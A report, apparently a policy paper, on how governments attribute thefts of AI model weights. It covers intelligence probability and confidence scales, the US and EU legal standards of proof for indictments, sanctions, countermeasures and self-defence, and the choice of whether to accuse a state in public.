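American analysts take their terms for how sure they are from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets their standards.

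| Directive 203 | Range | British yardstick | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
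| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

"Likely" starts at 55%, only slightly better than even, and "almost certain" can still mean a 5% chance of being wrong. The British ranges, unlike the American ones, have gaps between them and no term for an exactly even chance. A 42% chance that a suspect is responsible is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. Officials drafting a joint accusation should therefore share their percentages as well as the terms.

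PHIA prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than most intelligence allows. Readers can interpret the words as intended only if they have the scale that defines them.

These terms can be applied to a past theft because the probability describes what the analysts know about it, and can change when they learn more. PHIA's yardstick expressly covers past events. Still, *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* (Garzoni, 2024) describes a debate over whether the terms suit attribution. The objection is that they express the chance of something happening, whereas a theft has already happened and a given ministry either ordered it or didn't.

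### Confidence levels

Under Directive 203, confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the number and quality of sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. PHIA's method has analysts rate the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A low confidence rating means new evidence may overturn the judgement.

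Analysts can have high confidence in a judgement that something is only "likely". Suppose they know from complete server records and several reliable informants that two hacking teams shared the server that received a laboratory's weights, and that one team ran 70% of the operations on it. If nothing else separates the teams, the busier one is likely to be the thief. The analysts can have high confidence in that judgement because they understand the situation well, and another informant saying the same thing would not change the 70%.

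An "almost certain" judgment made with low confidence is harder to defend. Suppose the only evidence is an intercepted message in which an official orders the theft of a named model. The meaning is plain, so the analysts put the probability that the government is responsible at 95%. But they have no second source, so a single sign that the message was forged would invalidate the estimate.

National Intelligence University (2024), the US intelligence agencies' college, calls this pairing "nonsensical" in a paper on confidence levels. It argues that the factors that determine a confidence level should affect the probability just as much. The objection is mostly right, because an estimate of 95% leaves only 5% for all the ways it could be wrong combined, including a forged message. The directive doesn't forbid the pairing, but a minister who receives such an estimate should ask whether the 95%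 already allows for forgery.

The directive forbids putting a probability term and a confidence level in the same sentence. An acceptable report might read: "Group A very likely copied the weights. We have high confidence in this judgement because the laboratory's logs and two independent informants agree." ODNI added this rule after senior readers complained that they could not tell the two scales apart.

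The complaints continued, partly because the directive never defined the confidence levels. According to the university's paper, most agencies agreed on the three labels but not on the criteria for them. All put most weight on source quality, and some also considered the analysts' assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. In many products, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

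ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution does define the levels. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, quote its definitions:

- High confidence means beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative.
- Moderate confidence means clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives.
- Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way, but significant gaps remain.

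These definitions measure how far the evidence rules out other suspects, which is close to measuring probability. Under them, analysts could not have high confidence in the judgement about the shared server, because the second team is a reasonable alternative. "High confidence" in an American cyber attribution may therefore mean that the sources are good or that the conclusion is nearly certain, and readers need to ask which. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state group but gave neither a definition nor a probability.

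### How agencies agree and record dissent

When several American agencies write a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Council, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, normally assigns the drafting and runs the review. Analysts from each agency go through the draft and its sources, a process that can take months. They may settle a disagreement by changing the wording, splitting a judgement in two or recording that one agency differs. Directive 203 requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences.

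The best-known example is the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which ODNI published on 6 January 2017 with a note on method, *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wrote the assessment together. They had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign and that the GRU had used the Guccifer 2.0 persona to release stolen files. They also judged that Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances of winning, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

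So the NSA reached the same conclusion as the other agencies but thought the evidence was weaker. The published version includes no probability term for the judgement, so readers can't tell whether the agencies thought it 60% or 95% likely.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes how the split came about. The first draft said in a single finding that Russia aimed to undermine faith in the election, denigrate Hillary Clinton and help Trump. On 19 December 2016 analysts met to review the draft line by line. Everyone accepted high confidence for the first two goals, but the NSA and a few others objected to it for the third, citing the small number of sources, the lack of corroboration and the possibility of another explanation. The drafters then made the third goal a separate judgement so that the strong evidence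 for the first two would not make it look better supported than it was.

The review agreed with the NSA. According to the assessment's annex, high confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but the drafters had emphasised a single CIA report for this judgement. One clause in that report was so ambiguous that "five people read it five ways", according to a senior CIA officer. The drafters had also left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The review still found the assessment as a whole defensible and praised much of its sourcing.

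The review's obvious weakness is that Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered it and no other agency took part. But anyone can check the review's objection by comparing the single report with the annex's definition, and the NSA had raised the same objection in 2016, before Trump took office.

The review also shows why agreement between agencies can be weaker evidence than it seems. The CIA's analysts had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it. Most participants first saw the crucial report at the meeting. One business day before that meeting, the CIA's director, John Brennan, had told his staff that the agency heads already strongly agreed about Russia's intentions. Three agencies that rely on the same report have only one source, and analysts who know what their directors think may be slower to object. After a theft of model weights, a minister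 should ask which agencies had their own evidence.

### Multiplying the links

An attribution is usually "a series of judgments", as ODNI puts it. Later judgements may rest on earlier ones, so doubt accumulates.

Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a particular hacking company copied a laboratory's weights. If it did, they think there is an 80% chance that a ministry ordered the theft. The probability that both statements are true is

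P(company and ministry) = P(company) × P(ministry, given the company) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The claim that the company stole the weights on the ministry's orders is therefore 72% likely, although each of its links is at least 80% likely. In the directive's terms, the company is "very likely" the operator, but the whole claim is only "likely". If the analysts are 97% sure that anyone took the weights, and the 90% for the company assumes that someone did, the claim's probability falls to about 70%. A claim with four links, each 90% likely, would be 66% likely.

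The analysts have to estimate the 80% on the assumption that the company was the operator. If they have already lowered it to allow for doubt about that, multiplying by 90% counts the doubt twice.

The ministry might also have used somebody else. If the chance of that is 30% when the company is innocent, the probability that the ministry ordered the theft rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, to 75%. A government can use the 75% figure if it accuses only the ministry, but should use 72% if it also accuses the company.

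When a public statement gives a confidence level only for the best-supported finding, readers can easily apply it to the whole attribution. A press release might say that the company "very likely" stole the weights, then mention its contracts with the ministry in the next sentence. Many readers would conclude that the ministry was very likely responsible, although the analysts never made that judgment.

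A published probability may also cover only the link between the hacking group and the government. Rupp and Paulus quote a 2021 statement in which Japan's foreign ministry assessed that the Chinese government was "highly likely" to be behind APT40. Readers also need to know how sure Japan was that APT40 had carried out the attacks.

A report to ministers should therefore give a probability for each link and for the whole claim, and rate the evidence for each link separately. Analysts might have high confidence about the operator because of laboratory logs, while the case against the ministry depends on one informant. Whether a 72% probability is enough depends on what the government wants to do.

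### What governments tell the public

Published accusations seldom contain this much detail. Rupp and Paulus studied 164 official statements from 2014 to 2023 for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, now called interface. The study includes indictments, sanctions, technical warnings and ministers' statements, provided they tied an operation to a particular state.

| Country | Statements | Use of probability terms or confidence levels |
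|---|---|---|
| United States | 109 | Sometimes, for who was responsible, what methods they used or whether the operation was continuing |
| Germany | 32 | Sometimes, for whether a group belonged to a state's intelligence services |
| Australia | 17 | None explicit; it used verbs such as "confirm" and "assess" |
| Japan | 6 | Once, for China's link to APT40 |

Every statement gave some details of the operation, but only some offered evidence. Governments occasionally mentioned technical evidence or cited an agency or security company as their source, and they did so slightly more often in later years. Only a few statements gave a probability or confidence level, and Rupp and Paulus report no similar increase in how many did. Australia's former cyber ambassador, Tobias Feakin, hinted that his government aimed for proof beyond a reasonable doubt before accusing anyone, but the government didn't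 say so in its statements.

The clearest change came from the United States, which in 2020 began publishing technical advisories alongside some of its political statements and indictments, and had done so eight times by the end of the study. Outsiders can use these advisories to check part of the case. But the indicators and tradecraft in them concern the operator, so the public has to take much of the case against the sponsor on trust.

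Two-thirds of the statements came from the United States, so the overall trend mainly reflects American practice. The other three countries are US allies, so the results are weak evidence about China and Russia, which have also begun to make accusations.

### How often the judgements are right

There appears to be no public record of how often official cyber attributions prove correct. In a paper using information up to April 2019, National Intelligence University found that, despite years of revised guidance, confidence levels had not been shown to give readers an accurate idea of the uncertainty. The paper's prominent example of failure is the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence levels without explaining them. The analysis was flawed, and the search for the weapons after the 2003 invasion was fruitless. That failure is a reason for caution, but one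 case can't establish an error rate, especially for cyber attribution.

If the true answers were known, an agency could easily score its judgements by checking whether about nine in ten of the attributions it had rated at 90% were right. It would need many attributions to do this reliably. An agency that got four out of 20 wrong might look overconfident, but even one whose 90% estimates were perfectly calibrated would get at least four wrong about 13% of the time.

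Analysts usually can't check whether an attribution was right, because accused governments deny responsibility, suspects stay out of reach of the courts, and secret evidence is not released. Hugging Face did learn who had attacked it, but it had not named a suspect beforehand, so there was no judgement to check.

Most public statements also can't be scored, because they contain no probability. A confidence level can't be scored instead, because a rating of moderate confidence may have described the evidence fairly even if the judgement turns out to be wrong.

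Official reviews mostly examine how analysts reached a judgment, rather than whether it was correct. Directive 203 requires agencies to evaluate their reports against its standards for sourcing, reasoning and clarity. The CIA's 2025 review examined whether the evidence justified high confidence, not what Putin had actually wanted. Good methods should reduce errors, but these reviews don't measure by how much.

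Leaks, defectors or trials sometimes reveal years later whether an attribution was right. The server logs in the WhisperGate case supported the attribution to Unit 29155 but cast doubt on the charge against Amin Stigal. An agency that had recorded a separate probability for each link in the attribution could count its identification of the unit as a success and its identification of Stigal as a probable error. Analysts investigating a stolen model could keep such a record in secret, even if the government never published the probabilities.

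## The proof each kind of response requires

If analysts think it 75% likely that a foreign ministry ordered the theft of a model's weights, that is enough proof for some responses but not for others. A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before someone may make a given decision. Laws and courts express these standards in words, rarely as percentages. The standards don't rise steadily with the harm a response does. An American jury needs much stronger evidence to imprison one engineer than the State Department needs to cut an investment firm off from American banks.

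### Advisories and protests

No law sets how sure an agency must be before it publishes a technical advisory. If the advisory only lists the servers behind a theft, the agency needs evidence only about the servers. If it also names a government, the agency's own confidence levels are the only test. ODNI defines high confidence using the criminal courts' phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", but analysts apply it to their own work, and nobody argues for the accused.

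International law sets no standard of proof for a diplomatic protest. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations even lets a government expel another country's diplomats without explaining why. A minister who is 75% sure which state was responsible could summon its ambassador, while one who is 40% sure could do so in private and ask whether the ambassador's government was involved.

### Indictments and convictions

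American prosecutors normally need a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens, to find probable cause before they can charge someone with a serious federal crime. Probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, and it can exist even when guilt is less likely than not. The grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and may rely on hearsay.

Under the Justice Department's own stricter rules, prosecutors should bring a case only if they believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. They therefore can't count an intercepted message that an intelligence agency refuses to release in court, however convincing it is. But no court tests the prosecutors' judgment when the defendants will never stand trial, as with the officers in Chengdu in the i-Soon case.

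A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and all the jurors must agree. The defence sees the evidence and can challenge it. Even after a guilty verdict, the judge can acquit the defendant if no rational jury could have found the charge proved.

Few accusations against foreign organisations get that far. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years, and it can't bring the charges again. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a law firm commentary, says the criminal courts are often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result against a foreign competitor.

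### What the Ding case proved

American law separates stealing a trade secret from stealing one for a foreign government. Section 1832 of the federal criminal code covers ordinary theft of trade secrets, with up to 10 years in prison for each count. Section 1831, on economic espionage, allows up to 15 years, but the thief must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an agent or body it controls.

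The most important test of that requirement for AI is *United States v. Linwei Ding*. Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models. They were not model weights, but an employee's theft of weights would raise the same legal question.

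The US Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* charged Ding under both sections. He asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reports that Chhabria refused because section 1831 contains no such requirement. Guilt depends on the thief's state of mind, so someone who stole secrets hoping to impress a foreign ministry could be guilty of economic espionage even if the ministry had never heard of him. A conviction therefore does not by itself attribute the theft to a state.

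In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven under each section. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* described the evidence that he had meant to benefit China. In his application to a Chinese government talent programme, he wrote that he planned to help the country reach international standards in computing power. The department also said he had intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and specialised chips.

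Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts in August. In his order, which Mint quotes, he found too little evidence for a rational jury to be sure that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The dates mattered because the espionage counts concerned copying that had ended by April 2023, and the clearest signs of interest in the government came later. Mint dates a document about building a computing platform "suited to China's national conditions" to November 2023, and the application to the talent programme to later that year.

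Later conduct can be evidence of an earlier plan, and the jury evidently thought it was. But Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in the meantime, and he may have thought of government money only when he needed funding. Chhabria had raised his doubts at two hearings before he ruled (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

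Prosecutors had succeeded with similar evidence in *United States v. Zheng*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2024. According to the Federal Reporter's summary, Zheng had started two businesses in China to make turbine seals. He asked local governments for funding, explained how the businesses fitted national policy, and sent his American employer's turbine secrets to his partner. Because he was charged with conspiracy, prosecutors could prove his intent over the life of an agreement without matching it to the dates of particular downloads.

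Ding's convictions for theft stand for now, and in September Chhabria sentenced him to about a year in prison. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Justice Department was appealing against the espionage ruling, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing against his conviction. An appeals court could restore the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial. So far, the prosecution has proved that Ding stole Google's AI secrets, but not that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. Even a guilty verdict on every count would not have established that the government asked him to steal them, because the prosecution did not have to prove that.

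### American sanctions

On 19 October, while those appeals were pending, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies over the same theft. It could do so because the US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) does not require any benefit to a foreign government. The president must determine four things about a foreign person or company:

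- Someone stole trade secrets from an American person or company, and the theft was significant.
- The theft happened on or after 5 January 2023.
- It contributed materially, or is reasonably likely to lead, to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, or economic or financial health.
- The target knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it, or gave it significant support.

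"Knowingly" includes cases in which the target should have known. The government can therefore punish a developer that bought stolen weights without asking obvious questions, even if it can't prove that anyone there knew of the theft. Companies the target owns or controls are also liable, as are its chief executive and directors. The Act doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or require a conviction first.

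Once the president names a company in the required report to Congress, he must impose at least five of 12 listed sanctions unless he waives them in the national interest. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the Treasury's official notice, shows exactly five sanctions for each of three investment funds on the October list, including a freeze on the funds' American property and a ban on bank transfers.

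The funds are linked to MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the State Department says gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning. The Act does not oblige the government to hear a company's side before imposing sanctions, so MiraclePlus has to get them lifted afterwards. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have had to prove the disputed investment before any penalty.

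Ding began copying files in May 2022, but the government can't rely on anything he took before the Act took effect on 5 January 2023. It can point to copying in the months after the Act took effect, and to files he allegedly downloaded less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

The government had already used the Act in February 2026, when it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of software flaws, along with its owner and an affiliated company. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Peter Williams, an employee of an American defence contractor, had stolen eight secret hacking techniques. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies this as the first action under the Act. Williams had pleaded guilty and a jury had convicted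 Ding, so in both cases the government already had a criminal finding against the thief, which it might not have after a remote theft of weights.

A 2015 executive order gives the Treasury a separate power to impose sanctions for hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. Its officials generally act when they have "reason to believe" that the target meets the order's criteria. A company can challenge the decision in court, but the judge asks only whether the agency followed the law and had substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another would reject it. The judge may read classified evidence that the company never sees.

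Courts can still reject a weak case. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from treating Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, as a military company under a different law with the same standard of review. The department had relied largely on Xiaomi's plans to invest in AI and 5G and on a state award to its founder. The judge did not consider this substantial evidence, and the department later removed Xiaomi from its list of military companies. A case against an AI developer would need more than evidence that the Chinese government approved of its work.

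### The Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. Officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decide by majority vote whether to add a company. They need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

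Because a risk is enough, the officials don't have to establish who carried out a past theft. If a provenance test matched stolen weights to a developer's model, the officials could list that developer for what it might do with American chips while investigators were still determining how it got the weights. Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A listed company can ask the same officials to remove it, but removal requires a unanimous vote.

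### European sanctions and *Kadi II*

The European Union has had its own cyber sanctions since 2019. Member states must agree unanimously to sanction a person or company, and the target can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. Those courts require more proof than American courts usually do.

The governing case on EU sanctions, *Kadi II* (2013), concerned terrorism rather than cyber theft. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice held that such a decision needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". Judges must check whether the alleged facts are substantiated, not merely plausible. At least one of the stated reasons must be well supported and sufficient by itself to justify the sanction.

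The authorities, not Kadi, had the burden of proof for those reasons. They didn't have to give the court everything in their files, but the court could consider only what they gave it. Kadi denied the allegations in detail, and he won because the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

This affects which evidence a European government can use. An American agency might tell several European governments, in confidence, that an informant had identified the company behind a theft. That could persuade ministers to vote for sanctions, but they could then lose in court because the agency would not let the judges see the informant's report. The governments would be wise to build the case on laboratory logs, company records and published research, and to treat the informant's report as a reason to look for that evidence.

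### Countermeasures

Governments, rather than courts, first decide whether to take countermeasures. CCDCOE notes that the law of state responsibility has no general standard of proof, and that the court or other body hearing a dispute normally sets one. A government deciding whether to act may have no such body to ask, and lawyers disagree about what the government owes if it is wrong.

Jeremy Davis, in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, argues that a state which blames the wrong country bears the full risk of its mistake. The International Law Commission likewise warns, in its commentary on the 2001 articles, that a state relying on its own assessment acts "at its own risk". If the target committed no breach, even a careful investigation does not excuse the countermeasure. A government that is 75% sure it has identified the right country has a one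 in four chance of committing a wrongful act and owing reparation.

One objection is that this rule punishes careful states along with reckless ones. A skilled intelligence service leaves little evidence, so a victim that waits until it faces no legal risk may never act. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, instead uses the standard of whether a reasonable state would have reached the same conclusion in similar circumstances. This standard allows for incomplete evidence and urgent decisions.

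Davis's side replies that a wrongly accused state suffers the same harm whether or not the accuser's mistake was reasonable. The accuser also judges its own reasonableness, often from secret evidence. It would be strange if a successful false flag left the wrongly accused state with no claim against the state that harmed it.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a state can be required to act reasonably and still bear the risk of being wrong. Most of the manual's experts accepted both, holding that a state that takes countermeasures after a reasonable but mistaken attribution still commits a wrongful act. This seems fairer than excusing the mistake, which would leave the harm with the wrongly accused state, even though it had no part in the investigation. A government should therefore act only on an attribution that other governments would find reasonable, and choose a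 countermeasure for which it could afford to pay compensation.

Dederer and Singer (2019), in *Adverse Cyber Operations*, consider the proof a victim state needs when it has to justify countermeasures or self-defence. The state may have to do so years after acting, so it should preserve the evidence it had at the time.

### Force in self-defence

A state may use force in self-defence only after an armed attack. In *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, Finlay and Payne (2019) stress that a victim's lawful options depend on whether an operation is classified as one. Copying a model's weights would almost certainly not qualify, because it does not injure anyone or destroy anything. The leading case on proof is still useful because its evidence is much like that in a cyber investigation.

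In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, near Kuwait. The following April, a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf. The United States blamed Iran both times and attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, which decided the case, *Oil Platforms*, in 2003.

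The Court put the burden of proof on the United States, which had to show that Iran had carried out the attacks. Iran did not have to show that Iraq had fired the missile or laid the mine. If the evidence was insufficient at the end of the case, the United States' claim of self-defence failed.

As evidence about the missile, the United States offered satellite pictures of launch sites in territory that Iran had captured, a witness who had seen a missile pass, and a threat by Iran's president. The Court was not satisfied. The evidence about the mine was better, because the United States had found other moored mines in the area with serial numbers that matched those of mines aboard an Iranian ship. The Court still called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines.

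A matching serial number connects a mine to an owner's stock, much as private malware or a server that investigators have seen before connects an intrusion to a group. The match alone doesn't show who carried out the attack.

The Court never said exactly how much proof it wanted, and one of its judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised it for rejecting evidence without stating a standard. Other judgments give some guidance. In *Corfu Channel* the Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the events took place, but any inference had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. In the Bosnian genocide case it required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges. A government planning to use force should assume that 75% is far too low.

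The *Oil Platforms* judgment came 15 years after the second attack on the platforms, and the Court could hear the dispute only because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction in an old treaty. Many governments that respond to a cyber operation will never face a court, but they still have to convince allies who know the outcome of that case.

### Whether an accuser must show its proof

Having enough evidence to accuse a state is different from showing it. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to attribute it to that country. Another group, from 25 countries, repeated the language in 2021.

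Governments interpret the reports' statement that accusations "should" be substantiated in different ways. An accused state can cite it to demand evidence, and China and Russia have often called for proof. But "should" is weaker than "must", and the reports don't specify who has to receive the evidence or how much is enough. A government might show its evidence to three allies and claim to have substantiated its accusation.

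In 2016, Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, set out the US position that a state must act reasonably when it draws conclusions from its information, but that international law does not oblige it to reveal its evidence before responding. In 2018, Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, also denied any legal duty to disclose evidence, though both men accepted that an accuser needs it.

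In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, the legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) argues that the law should require governments that publicly blame a state for a cyberattack to release enough evidence for others to check or corroborate the claim. Her rule sets no percentage threshold for proof, and a government that keeps its suspicions to itself would have no duty to publish anything. She criticises the United States, France, the Netherlands and Britain for blocking the development of such standards.

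Part of her case is that security companies and university researchers can now test many technical claims, so a published file need not depend on trust in the accuser. A rule would also make it harder for a government to invent an accusation. If states showed what others had done in cyberspace, lawyers could see how states actually behave there, which they need to know before they can say what customary law requires.

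The main objection is that outsiders can't check some evidence without exposing its source. Under a strict version of the rule, a government whose best proof was one informant would have to endanger him or say nothing in public. Careful thieves would benefit most, because they leave the least technical evidence. A looser version that accepted partial evidence would leave accusers and accused arguing about how much was enough.

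The American and British position is stronger under current law. Rupp and Paulus found that only some of 164 official statements offered evidence, which is poor support for the idea that governments feel obliged to publish it. But as a proposal, Eichensehr's rule suits the theft of an AI model quite well. Much of the evidence about the operator would come from a laboratory's logs and a provenance test, which independent experts could examine, although evidence about the sponsor would be much harder to share with them.

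The law already requires prosecutors to show their evidence at trial, and EU governments to show some of theirs to a court if a target sues.

| Response | Who decides | Standard of proof | Who reviews it | Must the government show evidence? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical advisory | The agency | None in law; the agency's own confidence levels | Nobody outside, as a rule | No | Yes, by a correction |
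| Diplomatic protest | The foreign ministry | None in law | Nobody | No | Mostly |
| US indictment | Prosecutors and a grand jury | Probable cause | The trial court | To the grand jury, in secret | Yes, prosecutors can drop it |
| US conviction | A jury | Beyond a reasonable doubt | The trial judge and appeal courts | Yes, to the defence and jury | On appeal, but not time already served |
| US trade-secret sanctions | The president or a delegate | A "determination"; the Act names no level of proof | Probably the federal courts, with deference | An unclassified report to Congress, with an optional secret annex | Yes, but not the lost business |
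| Other US cyber sanctions | The Treasury | Reason to believe | Federal courts, which look for substantial evidence | To the court if the target sues; some may stay secret | Yes, but not the lost business |
| US Entity List | Officials from several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts | The same officials; courts only rarely | No | Yes, by unanimous vote |
| EU cyber sanctions | All member governments | Sufficiently solid factual basis | The EU's courts | Reasons to the target; supporting evidence to the court | Yes, but not the lost business |
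| Countermeasures | The injured state | Disputed; at least what a reasonable state would accept | An international court, if it has jurisdiction | No general duty; yes if a court hears the case | They should be reversible as far as possible |
| Force in self-defence | The state under attack | No settled wording; "highly suggestive" evidence failed | An international court, if it has jurisdiction | No general duty; yes if a court hears the case | No |

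## Deciding whether to accuse in public

A government that has enough proof to accuse another state doesn't have to do so. If its analysts are confident that a foreign intelligence service stole a laboratory's weights, ministers can say nothing, protest in private, publish a technical warning that names nobody, let a company name the culprit, or accuse the state openly. They can start quietly and go public later, but an open accusation is very hard to take back.

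### From silence to open accusation

Keeping an accusation private protects the government's sources. Thieves who don't know they have been identified may also keep using the same servers, so the government can continue watching them. But other laboratories get no warning, and Egloff and his co-author Max Smeets point out that a state which tolerates an activity for long enough may seem to accept it. The secret may also get out, because a hacking campaign often has several victims and any of them can go public first.

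A private protest lets the other government stop without public embarrassment. But it also alerts the thieves that they have been caught, and it does nothing to discourage other countries. In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) add that the accused may take a public accusation more seriously, because the accuser risks its sources by making it. Their study is a joint project of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

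A technical warning that doesn't name the responsible state gives defenders the indicators of compromise they need without starting a diplomatic quarrel. But naming the state draws more attention to the warning. Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's head of cybersecurity, said that network administrators have more alerts than they can handle and fix a flaw faster if they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Levite and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the government announces that it knows which state was responsible and will respond, but withholds the name.

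A government does itself less diplomatic harm if it lets a company such as Mandiant name the state responsible. But it gives up control of the timing and wording, and may still be blamed for the accusation. Some Chinese analysts believe that Washington acquiesces in such reports even when it has not supported them.

An open accusation makes it easier to win allies' support and to condemn the accused state at the United Nations. It also makes penalties possible, since American law requires the government to name the people and companies it sanctions or prosecutes. But the accused state may retaliate, its hackers may become more careful, and voters may demand a harsher response than ministers want. Other countries may also start publicly naming the accuser's own hackers.

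### Egloff and Smeets's framework

Egloff and Smeets advise governments to decide, before an intrusion happens, what they want public attribution to achieve. A government might want to establish a rule of acceptable behaviour, deter the attacker, disrupt its operations, help victims defend themselves, bring allies together or justify its intelligence agencies' budgets. Officials then consider four factors that make an accusation more or less useful for that goal.

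| Factor | What officials should ask | In a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | How sure are we, and what sources would we lose? | Laboratory logs cost less to reveal than an informant |
| Severity | How much harm did it do, and do we do the same? | The loss may be large, but most states accept some spying |
| Geopolitics | What else do we want from this state now? | An accusation could help or spoil other negotiations |
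| Follow-on action | What will we do next, and who will join us? | Sanctions on a developer need a named target |

Public exposure hurts an intruder most if the operation relied on expensive tools that nobody else had seen. A thief who logged in with an employee's password loses much less. A skilled government can also choose to reveal the methods it finds hardest to detect, so that the intruder switches to ones it can detect more easily.

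The framework's main example is a Russian attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four GRU officers with hacking equipment in a car outside its headquarters. The Netherlands expelled them but did not announce the case until 4 October, when it displayed copies of their passports and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to Moscow airport. The accusation revealed little about secret sources, because the evidence came from catching the men in the act. Nothing leaked before the announcement, so the Dutch had nearly six months to prepare and to arrange support from other governments.

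Egloff and Smeets think the case was a poor choice for setting a rule, because Western agencies also spy on international organisations. It made more sense as a way to disrupt the GRU. Investigators of a remote theft of model weights could rarely expect evidence this good, or evidence they could publish with so little downside.

They conclude that "more public attribution is not always better". Some attackers want the publicity, and an accusation can give other states ideas. Some people argue that Iran expanded its online influence operations partly because it saw how much attention Russia's had received. Frequent accusations can also give the public a skewed picture of cyber conflict, according to the American think tank CFR's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*

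Egloff and Smeets deliberately don't weight the factors or offer a scoring system, so two governments could answer every question identically and still decide differently. Their framework works as a checklist, but it can't show afterwards that a decision was wrong.

### The case for restraint after the OPM theft

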